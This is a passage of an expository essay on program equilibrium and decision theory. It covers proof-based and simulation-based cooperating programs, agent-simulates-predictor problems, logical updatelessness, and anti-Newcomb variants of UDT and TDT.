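4. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

This holds for every k. With the payoffs used here, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues define a version in which both searches have the same limit, k. To cooperate with its copy, this version has to prove that the copy defects against DefectBot, and the copy does so only because its own search, also of length k, finds nothing. The original PrudentBot handles such cases by searching for proofs in S+1, but adding an axiom does not help when the difficulty is the length of the proof. Whether S can prove in about k symbols that it contains no contradiction of about that length is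 an open problem in logic. If the proof PrudentBot needs fits under the limit, bounded PrudentBot cooperates with its copy and with DUPOC. If not, it defects against both. In either case, it defects against CooperateBot.

### How much the players know about each other

Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations with a set of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Each program scores 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scores 3 and the cooperator loses 1. When the programs can read each other's code, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which mutual cooperation has probability 1, 11/18 or 0. Designers may choose among programs at random. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each designer picks it with probability at least 1/9 in all of them.

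In the simulations, populations of programs then evolved, and a program's share grew when it earned more than the average. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. Adding two programs, one that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC and one that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, lowered this to 97.5%. These results assume that certain proofs about failed searches do not fit under the limit. If they do fit, 959 of the 1,000 original populations reached full cooperation.

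In a second set of simulations, each program receives only a signal that gives the probability that its opponent is each of the eight programs. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is at least α, which measures its caution. Transparency runs from 0, where the signal is uninformative, to 1, where it identifies the opponent. DUPOC loses its guarantee here because its opponent may not be one of the programs it has proved cooperative.

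Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency increases. With α at 0.8 and signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. With α at 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.14, or to 0.07 if the signals are based on the text of the code. Programs that require certainty need full transparency to cooperate. Mutual defection always remains an equilibrium.

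The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, and there is no single threshold under the opposite assumption about failed searches. Duclaux and colleagues expect something similar in large language models but have not tested this.

### Simulating the opponent with a small chance of stopping

Caspar Oesterheld (2019) found a way to cooperate without proofs. Two programs that simulate each other never finish, but a small random chance of stopping is enough to break the loop:

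```
def GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: run X(GroundedFairBot) and return the same action
```

Suppose two copies play with ε = 0.05. Each run of the program has a 5% chance of cooperating outright and otherwise simulates the other player, whose program does the same. The chain of simulations therefore ends with probability 1. It takes 20 runs on average, and more than 100 in about 0.6% of games. The last run returns C and each earlier run copies that answer, so both players always cooperate and get 3. The same holds if one copy contains an extra comment or uses a different value of ε.

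Against DefectBot, the program cooperates by chance 5% of the time. Its average payoff is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, and DefectBot's is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2. So the program can be exploited slightly, but a designer who submits DefectBot gets 1.2 instead of the 3 they would have got by submitting a cooperating program.

If the opponent cooperates with probability p, GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95p, and the opponent's average payoff is 1.2 + 2.75p − 0.95p². This payoff increases with p, from 1.2 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1, so full cooperation is the best reply. With these payoffs, that result requires ε to be at most 1/3. The calculation also assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the game. An opponent that could distinguish the simulation from the game would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game.

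With three players, the method can fail to stop, because each program has to simulate two others. If ε is 0.05, each run has a 95% chance of starting two more, and the process stops in only about 5% of cases. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer address this problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). If the programs' random choices are correlated, the programs can reach every achievable combination of payoffs in which each player gets more than the others could limit it to. Without correlation, a modified program still lets three players cooperate in the paper's main example, but it can't reach all of those combinations.

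Oesterheld thought simulation took less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that a proof search can be faster than simulation if it tries the right proof first. This helps most when the designer already knows what kind of opponent to expect, whereas simulation needs no such preparation.

### Does the designer choose the outcome in advance?

Slepnev complained that the known solutions for different programs favoured one outcome from the start. The complaint applies to every cooperating program in this section, because none of them uses the payoffs. Two FairBots would still cooperate if mutual defection had a payoff of 3 and mutual cooperation a payoff of 1. Nisan's agents, by contrast, compare the payoff of each action.

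Whether two copies of a program cooperate can depend on which action its designer makes conditional on a proof. DUPOC and CUPOD differ only in this choice, and the same theorem leads the first to cooperate with its copy and the second to defect. The designer's choice also matters for programs that use simulation. If GroundedFairBot returned D with probability ε instead of C, two copies would defect every time. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBot's condition for acting likewise breaks the tie between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

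In the Prisoner's Dilemma this hardly matters, because both designers prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and can see which outcome to aim for. It matters when the designers prefer different outcomes. Suppose that Ann and Bob want to meet, but Ann prefers the park and Bob the café. Ann's program goes to the park if it proves that Bob's does, and otherwise to the café. Bob's program goes to the café if it proves that Ann's does, and otherwise to the park. Since Bob's program goes to the park only if its search fails, Ann's program needs a proof that it fails. With unlimited searches, no such proof exists, because S would have to prove its own consistency. Ann's program therefore goes to the café and, by the same reasoning, Bob's goes to the park, so they don't meet.

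Barasz and colleagues say that the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games lead to bargaining problems of this sort, and they offer no way to resolve them. Even when both designers rank the outcomes the same way, it can be hard to build that ranking into their programs. Critch and colleagues add a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, more tempting and more harmful than defection. They ask for a program that aims first for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and takes the third action only if both fail. They leave this as an open problem because the second proof search would have to account for the failure of the first.

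One can answer that choosing the goal is the designer's job, not FairBot's. Program equilibrium explains why the designer has no reason to switch programs once the other side has also submitted FairBot. But two copies of DefectBot are also in equilibrium, so this does not explain how the designers come to choose FairBot. The evolving populations of Duclaux and colleagues partly explain this, since cooperation spread there because it earned higher payoffs, without anyone having picked it as the goal. Still, DUPOC had to be among the eight programs, and somebody had to make cooperation the action that needs a proof.

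## A weaker opponent that counts on being predicted

Ann and Bob fail to meet because they want different outcomes and nothing in their programs settles who gets their way. Players dividing a sum of money face the same conflict. Soares and Fallenstein describe such a game, which they credit to Slepnev. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A proof-based agent earns $5 against an exact copy of itself, but only $1 against a human it can predict perfectly.

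### Five dollars against a copy

Suppose the agent is modal UDT, which goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to one of them. Against an exact copy, the world program runs A twice:

```
def U():
    mine = A()
    theirs = A()
    return mine if mine + theirs <= 10 else 0
```

S proves that the two numbers are equal, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, so the agent only has to consider equal pairs. An agent that writes n gets n if n is at most 5, and nothing otherwise. S proves the resulting payoff for each of the eleven numbers, such as "A()=4 ⇒ U()=4" and "A()=6 ⇒ U()=0".

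As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the agent found a proof in S of a payoff above 5, it would act on that proof and make the theorem false. If S is sound, this can't happen, so the agent finds no proof for any payoff from 10 down to 6, stops at "A()=5 ⇒ U()=5" and writes 5. The copies split the whole $10 equally, although neither has a rule favouring equal shares.

### One dollar against a human

Suppose a human takes the copy's place. The agent can simulate this human completely, so we can treat them as a deterministic program, human(). The human doesn't know UDT in detail but has heard that it predicts very well. The agent will foresee whatever number the human writes and write the best reply. The best reply to 9 is 1, so the human writes 9.

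```
def U():
    mine = A()
    theirs = human()
    return mine if mine + theirs <= 10 else 0
```

1. S traces the human's reasoning to its end and proves human()=9.
2. S therefore proves "A()=1 ⇒ U()=1". It also proves that every other number pays 0, since 0 pays nothing and any number above 1 takes the total past 10.
3. As before, there is no proof of a higher payoff if S is sound.
4. The best provable payoff is 1. The agent writes 1, and the human gets $9.

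The human can't safely ask for the last dollar. If the human wrote 10, the agent would get 0 whatever it wrote, so it would write the first number it tried. Unless that number was 0, the human would get nothing either.

### Why greater reasoning power loses

Once the human has written 9, the agent's reply is the best available. The agent loses out because the human wrote 9 expecting that reply. Against a simple program known to always write 5, the same human would write 5, since writing 9 would earn nothing, and the program would earn $5.

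The agent's proofs don't capture this connection. The program human() never runs A; it contains a general argument about agents like A, which leads it to return 9. Once S proves human()=9, it also proves "A()=5 ⇒ human()=9", because a conditional with a true conclusion is true whatever its premise. The agent therefore treats the 9 as fixed when it compares its actions. It has no such theorem about its copy, because a proof of what the copy writes would also prove what the agent writes, and the search can't find such a proof before the agent has chosen. The agent does well against its copy partly because it can't work out the copy's number in advance.

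Soares and Fallenstein call it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent. If the agent were too weak to simulate the human, the human would have no reason to count on it to write 1.

### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher described the same effect in Newcomb's problem in April 2010, drawing on versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Dai and others had already discussed. In Drescher's problem, "agent simulates predictor", the predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power rather than running the agent's program. The agent can simulate the entire predictor, so it computes whether the large box is full and then treats the answer as fixed. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either case, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this argument without a simulation, so it leaves the large box empty. The prediction is correct,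 and the agent gets $1,000.

In a formal version, the predictor searches through short proofs in set theory about the agent's choice, and it fills the large box only if it proves that the agent takes that box alone. The agent searches through much longer proofs in Peano arithmetic, a weaker theory, starting with the highest payoff, $1,001,000.

1. Peano arithmetic can trace the predictor's short search line by line, and the agent's search is long enough to find the result. The agent therefore has a proof of what the large box contains.
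2. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both pays $1,001,000, so it takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the agent proves that taking both pays $1,000 and taking the large box alone pays nothing, so it takes both.
4. The agent takes both in either case. This argument assumes that Peano arithmetic is sound, which set theory can prove. Set theory therefore has a short proof that the agent takes both, without tracing the agent's long search.
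5. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

The result changes if the agent and predictor swap proof systems, so that the agent searches short proofs in set theory and the predictor searches long proofs in Peano arithmetic. Set theory has a short proof that the prediction will match the agent's choice, because Peano arithmetic is sound and the predictor has time to trace the agent's whole run. The agent therefore proves that taking only the large box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000. It takes only the large box and earns a thousand times as much as before, with a shorter search. It does better because it can prove that the predictor is reliable but cannot compute the prediction.

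The agent that takes both boxes assigns $0 to taking the large box alone, even though an agent would have got $1,000,000 if the predictor could prove that it would do this. This is a problem for the agent's method even if one defends its choice by pointing out that it has no proof that the prediction will be right. It lacks this proof because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that set theory is consistent.

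A reader of Slepnev's formal version asked whether the agent could notice the problem by proving that any decision based on a very long proof earns only $1,000. Another participant replied that it could, but its decision rule gave it no way to respond. Finding the long proof does no harm if the agent then ignores it, but the rule has no provision for ignoring a valid proof.

### Chicken, and whether the problem is fair

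A smaller version of the number game appears in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2015), by a Less Wrong contributor writing as Gram_Stone. The numbers run from 0 to 3, and the total must not exceed 3. Writing 1 counts as cooperating and writing 2 as defecting:

| | Column player writes 1 | Column player writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player writes 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
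| **Row player writes 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The weaker player defects, expecting the stronger one to foresee this and cooperate. A commenter objected that this is not really a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting is the better reply to either move. Here the best reply to a player who defects is to cooperate, as in Chicken. Another reader agreed, with the small difference that a driver who swerves prefers the other to swerve too, while a player who writes 1 gets $1 whatever the other player writes. The same reader recalled that God would lose at Chicken, because God would know that a committed human driver would not swerve.

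Some readers thought that the weaker player must also be a perfect predictor, since the human correctly foresees the reply. Gram_Stone answered that the human knows only one general fact, that the opponent predicts well. The opponent doesn't have to predict perfectly. If it predicts correctly with probability p and gives the best reply to its prediction, defecting earns the weaker player 2p on average, while cooperating always earns 1, so defecting is better whenever p exceeds 1/2.

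Readers also disagreed about whether the human had made a commitment. One compared the human to a player who shows their number and leaves the room, an ordinary bargaining advantage that needs no special theory of prediction. Another insisted that the human had only made a move. The difference matters little in this game, because the agent faces a 9 that it cannot change either way. One commenter said that even a rock on the accelerator wins at Chicken, but others replied that a rock has nothing to lose and so can't win anything. A player who deliberately becomes less intelligent to gain the rock's advantage still needs the opponent to find out in time, as with any commitment.

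Another objection to the formal version of Drescher's problem was that the predictor can use the soundness of the agent's system, but the agent can't use the soundness of the predictor's. If each system had an axiom asserting the other's consistency, both would be inconsistent. A participant in a later discussion doubted that the problem was fair when the predictor reads the agent's code but ignores its past choices. Over many rounds, a predictor that learns from those choices can give the agent a reason to take one box. Another participant answered that this reason disappears if the agent can tell when it is in the last round, and that even a fairly weak predictor could foresee this.

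These complaints have less force against the number game. The human needs no special axiom, only a true belief about how the agent replies to each number. Some definitions of a fair problem allow a payoff to depend on those replies. If the human knew that the agent would answer 9 with 10, the human would get nothing by writing 9 and would ask for less.

### Choosing a policy early

The agent could therefore do better by choosing a whole policy, which gives a reply to every number the human might write. Suppose that the human knows the policy and writes the number that earns the most against it:

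| Agent's policy | Human writes | Agent earns | Human earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the best reply to the human's number | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Always write 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always write 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

UDT already chooses policies, but those policies specify how to respond to observations, and the agent learns the human's 9 by proof instead. The proposed fix, which researchers call "logical updatelessness", treats the results of long computations like observations, so the agent decides how to respond to them before it has them. Such an agent may prove that its opponent will drive straight, but it still takes into account that its own policy can affect what the opponent does.

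Demski worked out a version in late 2017 in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. It replaces proof search with a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The probabilities behave like prices in a betting market, where traders profit from correcting errors. The agent makes its decision in three stages:

1. Run the inductor for a short time.
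2. Use its probabilities at that point to choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. A policy is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities and returns an action.
3. Run the inductor for much longer, and let the chosen policy determine the action.

In Drescher's problem, suppose the predictor computes for longer than stage 1 but not as long as stage 3. At stage 1, the agent does not yet know what the predictor will do, but it can expect the prediction to match its policy, so a policy of taking one box looks best. The predictor has time to simulate this choice of policy, so it fills the large box. By stage 3, the agent can compute that the box is full, but it follows its policy and leaves the $1,000 behind.

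The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, the agent can take one box with a probability just above 95%. Taking both boxes the rest of the time gives it an almost 5% chance of an extra $1,000, worth nearly $50 on average. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predictor's confidence, the best policy is to take one box every time.

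An inductor can come to assign high probability to the conclusions of a predictor with stronger axioms, because those conclusions keep turning out to be right. Cutting an ordinary proof search short does not have the same effect, because a short search in Peano arithmetic cannot prove such a predictor reliable, however good its record.

### When to stop computing

Demski calls this method a "dirty trick" because it works only if the first stage ends at the right time. The agent must compute long enough to have sensible beliefs but choose a policy before it learns the fact it should not treat as fixed. The theory gives no way to find that moment. Ending the first stage sooner solves more problems of Drescher's kind, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies and has to give weight to stranger possibilities. Demski later added that logical induction guarantees almost nothing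 about beliefs after a short computation.

*Predictable Exploration*, which describes the same method, considers adding more stages, so that the agent first decides how to decide. Some stage still has to come first, so the designer still has to say how early a stage may safely have that power. A reader of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposed judging the timing by human intuitions about what an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too much may give influence over its actions to beings that do not exist, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

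Sometimes the agent has the unwanted information from the start. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but never existing would be worse. An agent that doesn't yet know whether it exists will choose a policy of planting. But if its axioms or sense data already imply that it exists, then even at the earliest stage planting seems to have only a downside. The method also fails on Troll Bridge, because the first stage eventually reaches the argument against crossing if it keeps growing, however slowly.

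### When both players commit first

An agent that always writes 9 earns $9 against a human who knows this and adapts. One commenter on Gram_Stone's version asked why the agent would not rewrite itself to always write 9. But if its opponent had the same idea, both would write 9 and get nothing.

Exact copies avoid this outcome if they can tell that their policies match, because each can then infer that if it writes 9, the other will too. But if two agents have different code and one finishes its first stage sooner, the slower agent may be able to compute the faster one's policy and respond by writing 1. Each designer therefore has a reason to make their agent's first stage shorter than the opponent's, even though a shorter stage produces worse beliefs.

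Demski's objection that updateless agents race to make the least informed decision applies here. He adds that the task gets harder as the time for it shrinks, because the agent has to choose a policy for every case instead of an action for one. He also compares the agents to people trying to agree on rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. An agent can coordinate with its copies this way because they all start with the same beliefs, but two different agents that set aside what they have learned have no reason to expect their remaining beliefs to agree.

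*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers only a guess about the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is that each agent might cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the one it assigns to the other's cooperation. Two such agents would push each other towards full cooperation, but this is not an equilibrium, because either could gain by cooperating slightly less. Demski expected the outcome to change dramatically if the agents' first stages had different lengths.

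Dai still counted the problem as open in 2023. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, his list of puzzles, includes the race to commit first. He says this race extends into "logical time", the order in which agents work things out rather than the order in which they act, and that it is unclear how to make the most obvious form of logical updatelessness work. He no longer knew whether UDT was on the right track, and he knew of no definitive solution to any puzzle on the list.

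In another of Dai's puzzles, the simpler agent also does better, though nobody predicts individual opponents. Most members of a population follow TDT or UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. They meet in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Suppose that one in ten follows CDT and defects, while the others cooperate because they will probably meet someone who reasons as they do. With the payoffs used earlier, the cooperators average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the defectors average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The cooperators would do worse if they all defected, because everyone would then get 1.

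## A predictor that simulates the agent's decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the program of whoever is playing. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, posted on Less Wrong by drnickbone in 2012, changes the problem so that the predictor runs the same TDT program for every player. A player who follows TDT therefore has a copy inside the predictor, and it earns less than players who have no copy.

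### Problem 1

The predictor, who always tells the truth, announces that it has already simulated an agent running TDT in this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in the large box if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if the simulated agent took both. The small box holds $1,000 as usual. Let T be the simulated program and A the player's program:

```
def U():
    small = 1000
    large = 1000000 if T() == 1 else 0            # the same T for every player
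    return large if A() == 1 else large + small   # the player's choice
```

T reasons about the version of this program in which T is also the player.

If the player is T, this is Newcomb's problem again. The player proves that its choice matches the simulated one, so taking only the large box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. It therefore takes only the large box.

A player who follows CDT takes both boxes, as in Newcomb's problem, without needing to know what T did. Because T took only the large box, this player gets $1,001,000. The gap is much wider if the small box holds $999,999, since T still takes only the large box and gets $1,000,000, while the CDT player gets $1,999,999.

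A truthful predictor must make the same announcement to the simulated agent. A proof-based T never runs U, so this doesn't require the endless series of simulations that some readers expected. T can't tell whether it is the player or the simulation, but it reasons the same way in both cases.

A proof-based rival may find it harder to profit than a CDT player. Suppose T is Slepnev's 2011 agent, which has a provability oracle and the chicken rule. S cannot prove T()=1, because it would then also prove T()≠2, and the chicken rule would make T take both boxes. A rival that relies on S therefore can't prove that the large box is full, but a rival with a stronger system that proves S sound can prove it and take both boxes. A program that always takes both gets $1,001,000 without proving anything.

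### Copies that differ by a comment

A trivial edit to its code might let a TDT agent avoid this problem. One reader imagined two programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for a comment containing the program's name. The predictor reveals that it simulated Alice. If Alice is playing, it sees that the simulated code is its own and takes only the large box. If Bob is playing, it sees that the simulated code differs from its own, concludes that it is not the simulated agent, and takes both boxes.

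If Bob also treated Alice as a separate program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two would defect against each other. The reader argued that the cases differ because in Problem 1, the simulated Alice examines Alice's code, while Bob examines code that is not its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each examines a program that matches its own except for a comment, so both face the same question and should reach the same answer. Another participant objected that Bob examines the same code in both problems but treats it as equivalent to its own only in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

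A proof-based Bob's choice depends on whether S proves that Bob and Alice return the same value. If S proves this, Bob assigns $1,000,000 to taking the large box alone and $1,000 to taking both, so it takes only the large box. A third participant noted that TDT is supposed to look for anything logically equivalent to itself, not just identical text. An agent that recognises near copies well enough to cooperate with them may therefore also recognise the predictor's simulation and leave the extra $1,000 behind.

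drnickbone gave two further reasons for doubting the escape. Variants of TDT that can prove themselves separate would, like CliqueBot, cooperate only with exact copies. And each variant would still lose in the version of Problem 1 that simulates that variant. The predictor could also block the trick by revealing only that the simulated program follows TDT. Bob could then no longer rule out being the simulated agent.

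### Would the agent rewrite itself?

*Identity and quining in UDT* (2015) describes the same problem with a UDT agent in the simulation and calls it the "UDT anti-Newcomb problem". A UDT player gets $1,000,000 and a CDT player gets $1,001,000. According to the post, a UDT agent would choose to rewrite itself if it could, which would be a problem for a theory meant to make such rewriting unnecessary. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them. UDT would fail to tile in this problem.

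Whether the claim is right depends on what the predictor simulates. If the simulated agent can also rewrite itself, it makes the same decision as the player. Rewriting then turns both into programs that take both boxes, so the large box is empty and the player gets $1,000. A UDT agent would therefore decline. If only the real player can rewrite itself, the simulated agent still takes only the large box, and the rewritten player gets $1,001,000. But a UDT player that remembers the offer could take both boxes without rewriting itself, since a UDT policy can give different answers to different inputs and the simulated agent never saw the offer. Rewriting helps only if the agent has the option beforehand and then sees exactly what the simulated agent sees.

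### Identifying an agent by its origin

The post attributes the difficulty to how UDT agents locate themselves. A UDT agent treats every part of the world that runs its source code as something its decision controls, including the predictor's simulation in the anti-Newcomb problem. The post objects that someone who builds an agent to control a robot knows the agent is in the robot, so it is unclear why the agent should count itself as being anywhere else just because the same code runs there.

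The proposed repair identifies the agent by its origin. The post calls whatever produced the agent its "precursor", which may be a human programmer or an earlier version of the agent. The agent asks what its precursor would have wanted to build. In the UDT anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor simulates UDT no matter what the precursor builds, so the best program to build is one that takes both boxes. The repaired agent takes both and gets $1,001,000.

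The predictor could simulate the repaired theory instead. The post uses the name XDT for the correct decision theory, whatever it turns out to be, and considers a predictor that simulates XDT. The precursor can't affect what the simulated agent does, so it compares the payoffs within each row:

| What the simulated agent takes | Payoff for taking only the large box | Payoff for taking both |
|---|---|---|
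| **Only the large box** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Both boxes** | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in each row, so XDT takes both. The simulated XDT agent also takes both, which leaves the large box empty, so an XDT player gets $1,000. The post accepts this result because no other program would have earned the precursor more.

A commenter, Manfred, thought an XDT agent should take the $1,000,000, because its choice determines what is in the box. The author replied that a decision algorithm is correct if a rational precursor would do at least as well by building it as by building any other. Manfred agreed with that definition but thought it led to a different answer. He also suggested that an agent might avoid being beaten by others in such problems if it stopped trying to maximise its payoff.

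The repair avoids an unfavourable comparison, but at a cost of at least $999,000. UDT gets $1,000,000 in the problem that simulates UDT, though its rivals get $1,000 more. In the problem that simulates XDT, XDT and its rivals all get the same amount, which is at most $1,000. The repair still gives the usual answer in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor there runs whatever program the precursor built, and a precursor would want that program to take only the large box.

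### Turning the repair into a formula

Let x be an input, f a policy, and P the precursor, a program that outputs the agent's program. E[U | c] is the expected payoff given c, where the probabilities also cover mathematical facts the agent hasn't worked out. UDT chooses its policy by this rule:

```
choose f to maximise  E[ U | A(x) = f(x) for every x ]
```

A appears in its own rule through quining, so the assumption applies wherever A runs. The simplest repair replaces A with the program the precursor outputs:

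```
choose f to maximise  E[ U | P()(x) = f(x) for every x ]
```

P() is the program and P()(x) is what it returns for input x. The agent no longer needs its own source code. But suppose the predictor simulates an agent using this rule, and the player has enough computing power to suspect that its precursor built such an agent. Assuming that P() takes only the large box then gives the player evidence that agents using the rule do the same, including the simulated one. The player may therefore take only the large box, for the same reason a UDT agent does.

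The next version assumes that the precursor built a table of answers:

```
choose f to maximise  E[ U | P() = a table listing f(x) for every x ]
```

A table does no reasoning, so what it returns is no evidence about an agent that reasons by the rule. But the table needs a row for every possible input. For inputs of just 100 bits, that is about 10^30 rows. The agent could instead consider all programs π that the precursor might have written:

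```
choose π to maximise  E[ U | P() = π ],  then run π on the actual input
```

This rule can fail to stop, because the best π may be a program that follows the same rule and starts the search again. The post therefore sets a time limit. The agent spends part of its time choosing π and the rest running it, and it compares programs that first wait as long as the search takes and then run π. The agent still ignores its actual input while it searches, which is wasteful, but ordinary UDT has the same fault.

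An agent could save effort by choosing only an output y for the input it has received:

```
choose y to maximise  E[ U | P() begins "if the input is x, return y" ]
```

This fails in problems where the agent also has to take into account what it would do with other inputs. The last version puts quining back:

```
choose y to maximise  E[ U | P() = this program with
                             "if the input is x, return y" added at the start ]
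```

Copies that receive different inputs can now take each other into account, but agents without access to their source code can't use this rule.

All the repaired rules need a formal description of the precursor. The post concedes that a human programmer could not realistically write a formal model of herself into the agent, and it leaves a more general description for later work.

Dai also raised the problem that an agent with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and find out which program it actually wrote. The agent would then know that every other assumption about P() was false, and would again be asking what follows from something impossible. The author suggested calculating the expectations with only as much computing power as the precursor had, and using the rest to compare more programs. Like the early choice of policy in the previous section, this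 works by keeping the agent from learning too much before it chooses.

### Copies that arise by coincidence

Another reader, V_V, objected that quining allows agents to cooperate with their copies, and that agents identified by origin would lose this ability. The author replied that two XDT agents will cooperate if their precursors are symmetric, because assuming what one precursor builds then determines what the other builds. An agent that considers all programs its precursor might have written can also cooperate with an ordinary UDT agent, since one of those programs is a UDT agent. The author counted this in favour of that version because the other versions did not seem to share this property.

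Under this reply, the agent no longer cooperates with some exact copies of itself. If someone copies the agent after its precursor builds it, or copies the precursor and has that copy build another agent, the precursor's decision determines what both agents do, so it should build an agent that cooperates. But if the same program arises elsewhere by coincidence, the precursor can't affect that copy, and the author argues that cooperating with it is not always rational. If the copy cooperates, the precursor gets 5 by building a defector instead of 3 by building a cooperator.

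If an agent defects because it believes its match with an exact copy is a coincidence, the copy reasons the same way and also defects. Each gets 1, whereas two UDT agents would have got 3 each, although, as in the problem that simulates XDT, no other program would have earned the precursor more against this opponent.

It may also be hard to say when a match is a coincidence. Two programmers who independently write the same long program have probably done so for similar reasons, in which case their decisions are linked. A comment on *Can you control the past* describes an agent that ignores such earlier links. A CDT agent that rewrites itself to do better in Newcomb's problem becomes what some people call "Son-of-CDT". This agent takes only the large box if the predictor studied it after the rewriting, but it ignores correlations from before. The performance of an agent identified by origin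 therefore depends on which links its precursor takes into account.

### The submission game

In 2009 Dai gave an example in which a designer does best to build an agent that defects. A predictor has two programs that follow TDT and cannot rewrite themselves, and a designer submits a third. The two TDT programs first receive the third program's source code. The predictor then picks two of the three at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and neither knows which program it is playing against.

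Suppose the designer submits a CDT program, which always defects. Each TDT program that plays has a 50% chance of facing the other TDT program and a 50% chance of facing the defector. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating gives it 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 on average. Defecting gives it 1, because the other TDT program would then defect too. The TDT programs therefore cooperate, and the defector gets 5 whenever it plays, compared with the 3 that a third TDT program would have got in its place.

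A designer who follows TDT would also submit the defector. If this designer had to play in person but could first rewrite itself, it would turn itself into a defector, because the other two programs can't do the same. *Identity and quining in UDT* suggests that the repaired theories handle the game correctly. The submitted agent treats the designer as its precursor and finds no strong link between what the designer builds and what the other two programs do, so it defects.

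Yudkowsky suggested that the TDT programs could adopt a policy of defecting whenever the designer submits a defector. The designer would then get 1 by submitting a defector and 3 by submitting a cooperator. If the designer submitted a defector anyway, carrying out the threat would leave the TDT programs with 1 each instead of an average of 1.5. Whether the threat works depends on who can commit first, which Yudkowsky called an open problem. He also asked how the two TDT programs came to be in the game if submitting a defector is always sensible. The predictor put them there in Dai's story, but if many designers reasoned in the same way, their choices would be linked, and they would all get 1.

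Dai later gave a more concrete case, in which an AI built by humans meets one built by aliens and each must decide whether to arm. He concluded that if both sides used the repaired theory, the human-built AI's choice would depend on how strongly correlated it thought its designer's decisions were with those of the aliens' designer. He thought this made sense unless the AI simulated its designer and learned what the designer had done.

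### Is Problem 1 fair?

One reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT* compared Problem 1 to problems whose rules name a theory. The reader invented Alphabetic Decision Theory, which chooses the option whose description comes first alphabetically. It beats every other theory if a predictor pays its followers $1,000 and tortures everyone else. drnickbone agreed that such problems are unfair and gave an example called Discrimination, in which the large box is empty if the player runs TDT.

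In Problem 1, however, the predictor puts the same amount in the boxes for every player, and any two players who take the same boxes leave with the same amount. The discussion of *Identity and quining in UDT* uses two definitions of a fair problem:

- An action-determined problem is one in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does. CDT is optimal in these problems.
- A decision-determined problem is one in which the payoff may also depend on what the agent would do or what others predict it will do. This wider class, due to Yudkowsky, includes Newcomb's problem, and its members are the problems in which UDT is supposed to be optimal.

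Problem 1 meets both definitions, because T's choice is the same whoever is playing. On the narrower definition it is fairer than Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the large box depend on a prediction about the player.

Some readers still thought that TDT does not face the same problem as other theories, because every other player knows that it is not the simulated agent. T lacks this information because of which program it is, and no decision it could make would change that. Another reader accepted this but pointed out that Yudkowsky's definition does not count the problem as unfair. drnickbone was willing to narrow the definition and asked for proposals. A narrower definition would also have to explain why Newcomb's problem is fair, since defenders of CDT have long complained that its predictor rewards irrational agents.

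Another version of the problem treats both theories alike. The predictor flips a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent, and fills the large box if the simulated agent takes only that box. Each theory has an equal chance of being in the simulation. Its average payoff depends on what its own agents do and what the other theory's agents do:

| | Other theory's agents take only the large box | Other theory's agents take both |
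|---|---|---|
| **Own agents take only the large box** | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| **Own agents take both** | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT agents take only the large box and average $500,000, while CDT agents take both and average $501,000. (The comment describing this version mistakenly gives the second figure as $500,500.) If TDT agents also took both boxes, everyone would get $1,000.

Another reader replied that the CDT agents are making a mistake that just happens to cost them less. Each theory's agents average $499,000 more if they take only the large box, whatever the other theory's agents do. By that measure, TDT agents choose well, and CDT agents finish ahead only because they benefit from the TDT agents' choice. Anyone who judges theories by which agent ends up richest must still count this as a win for CDT.

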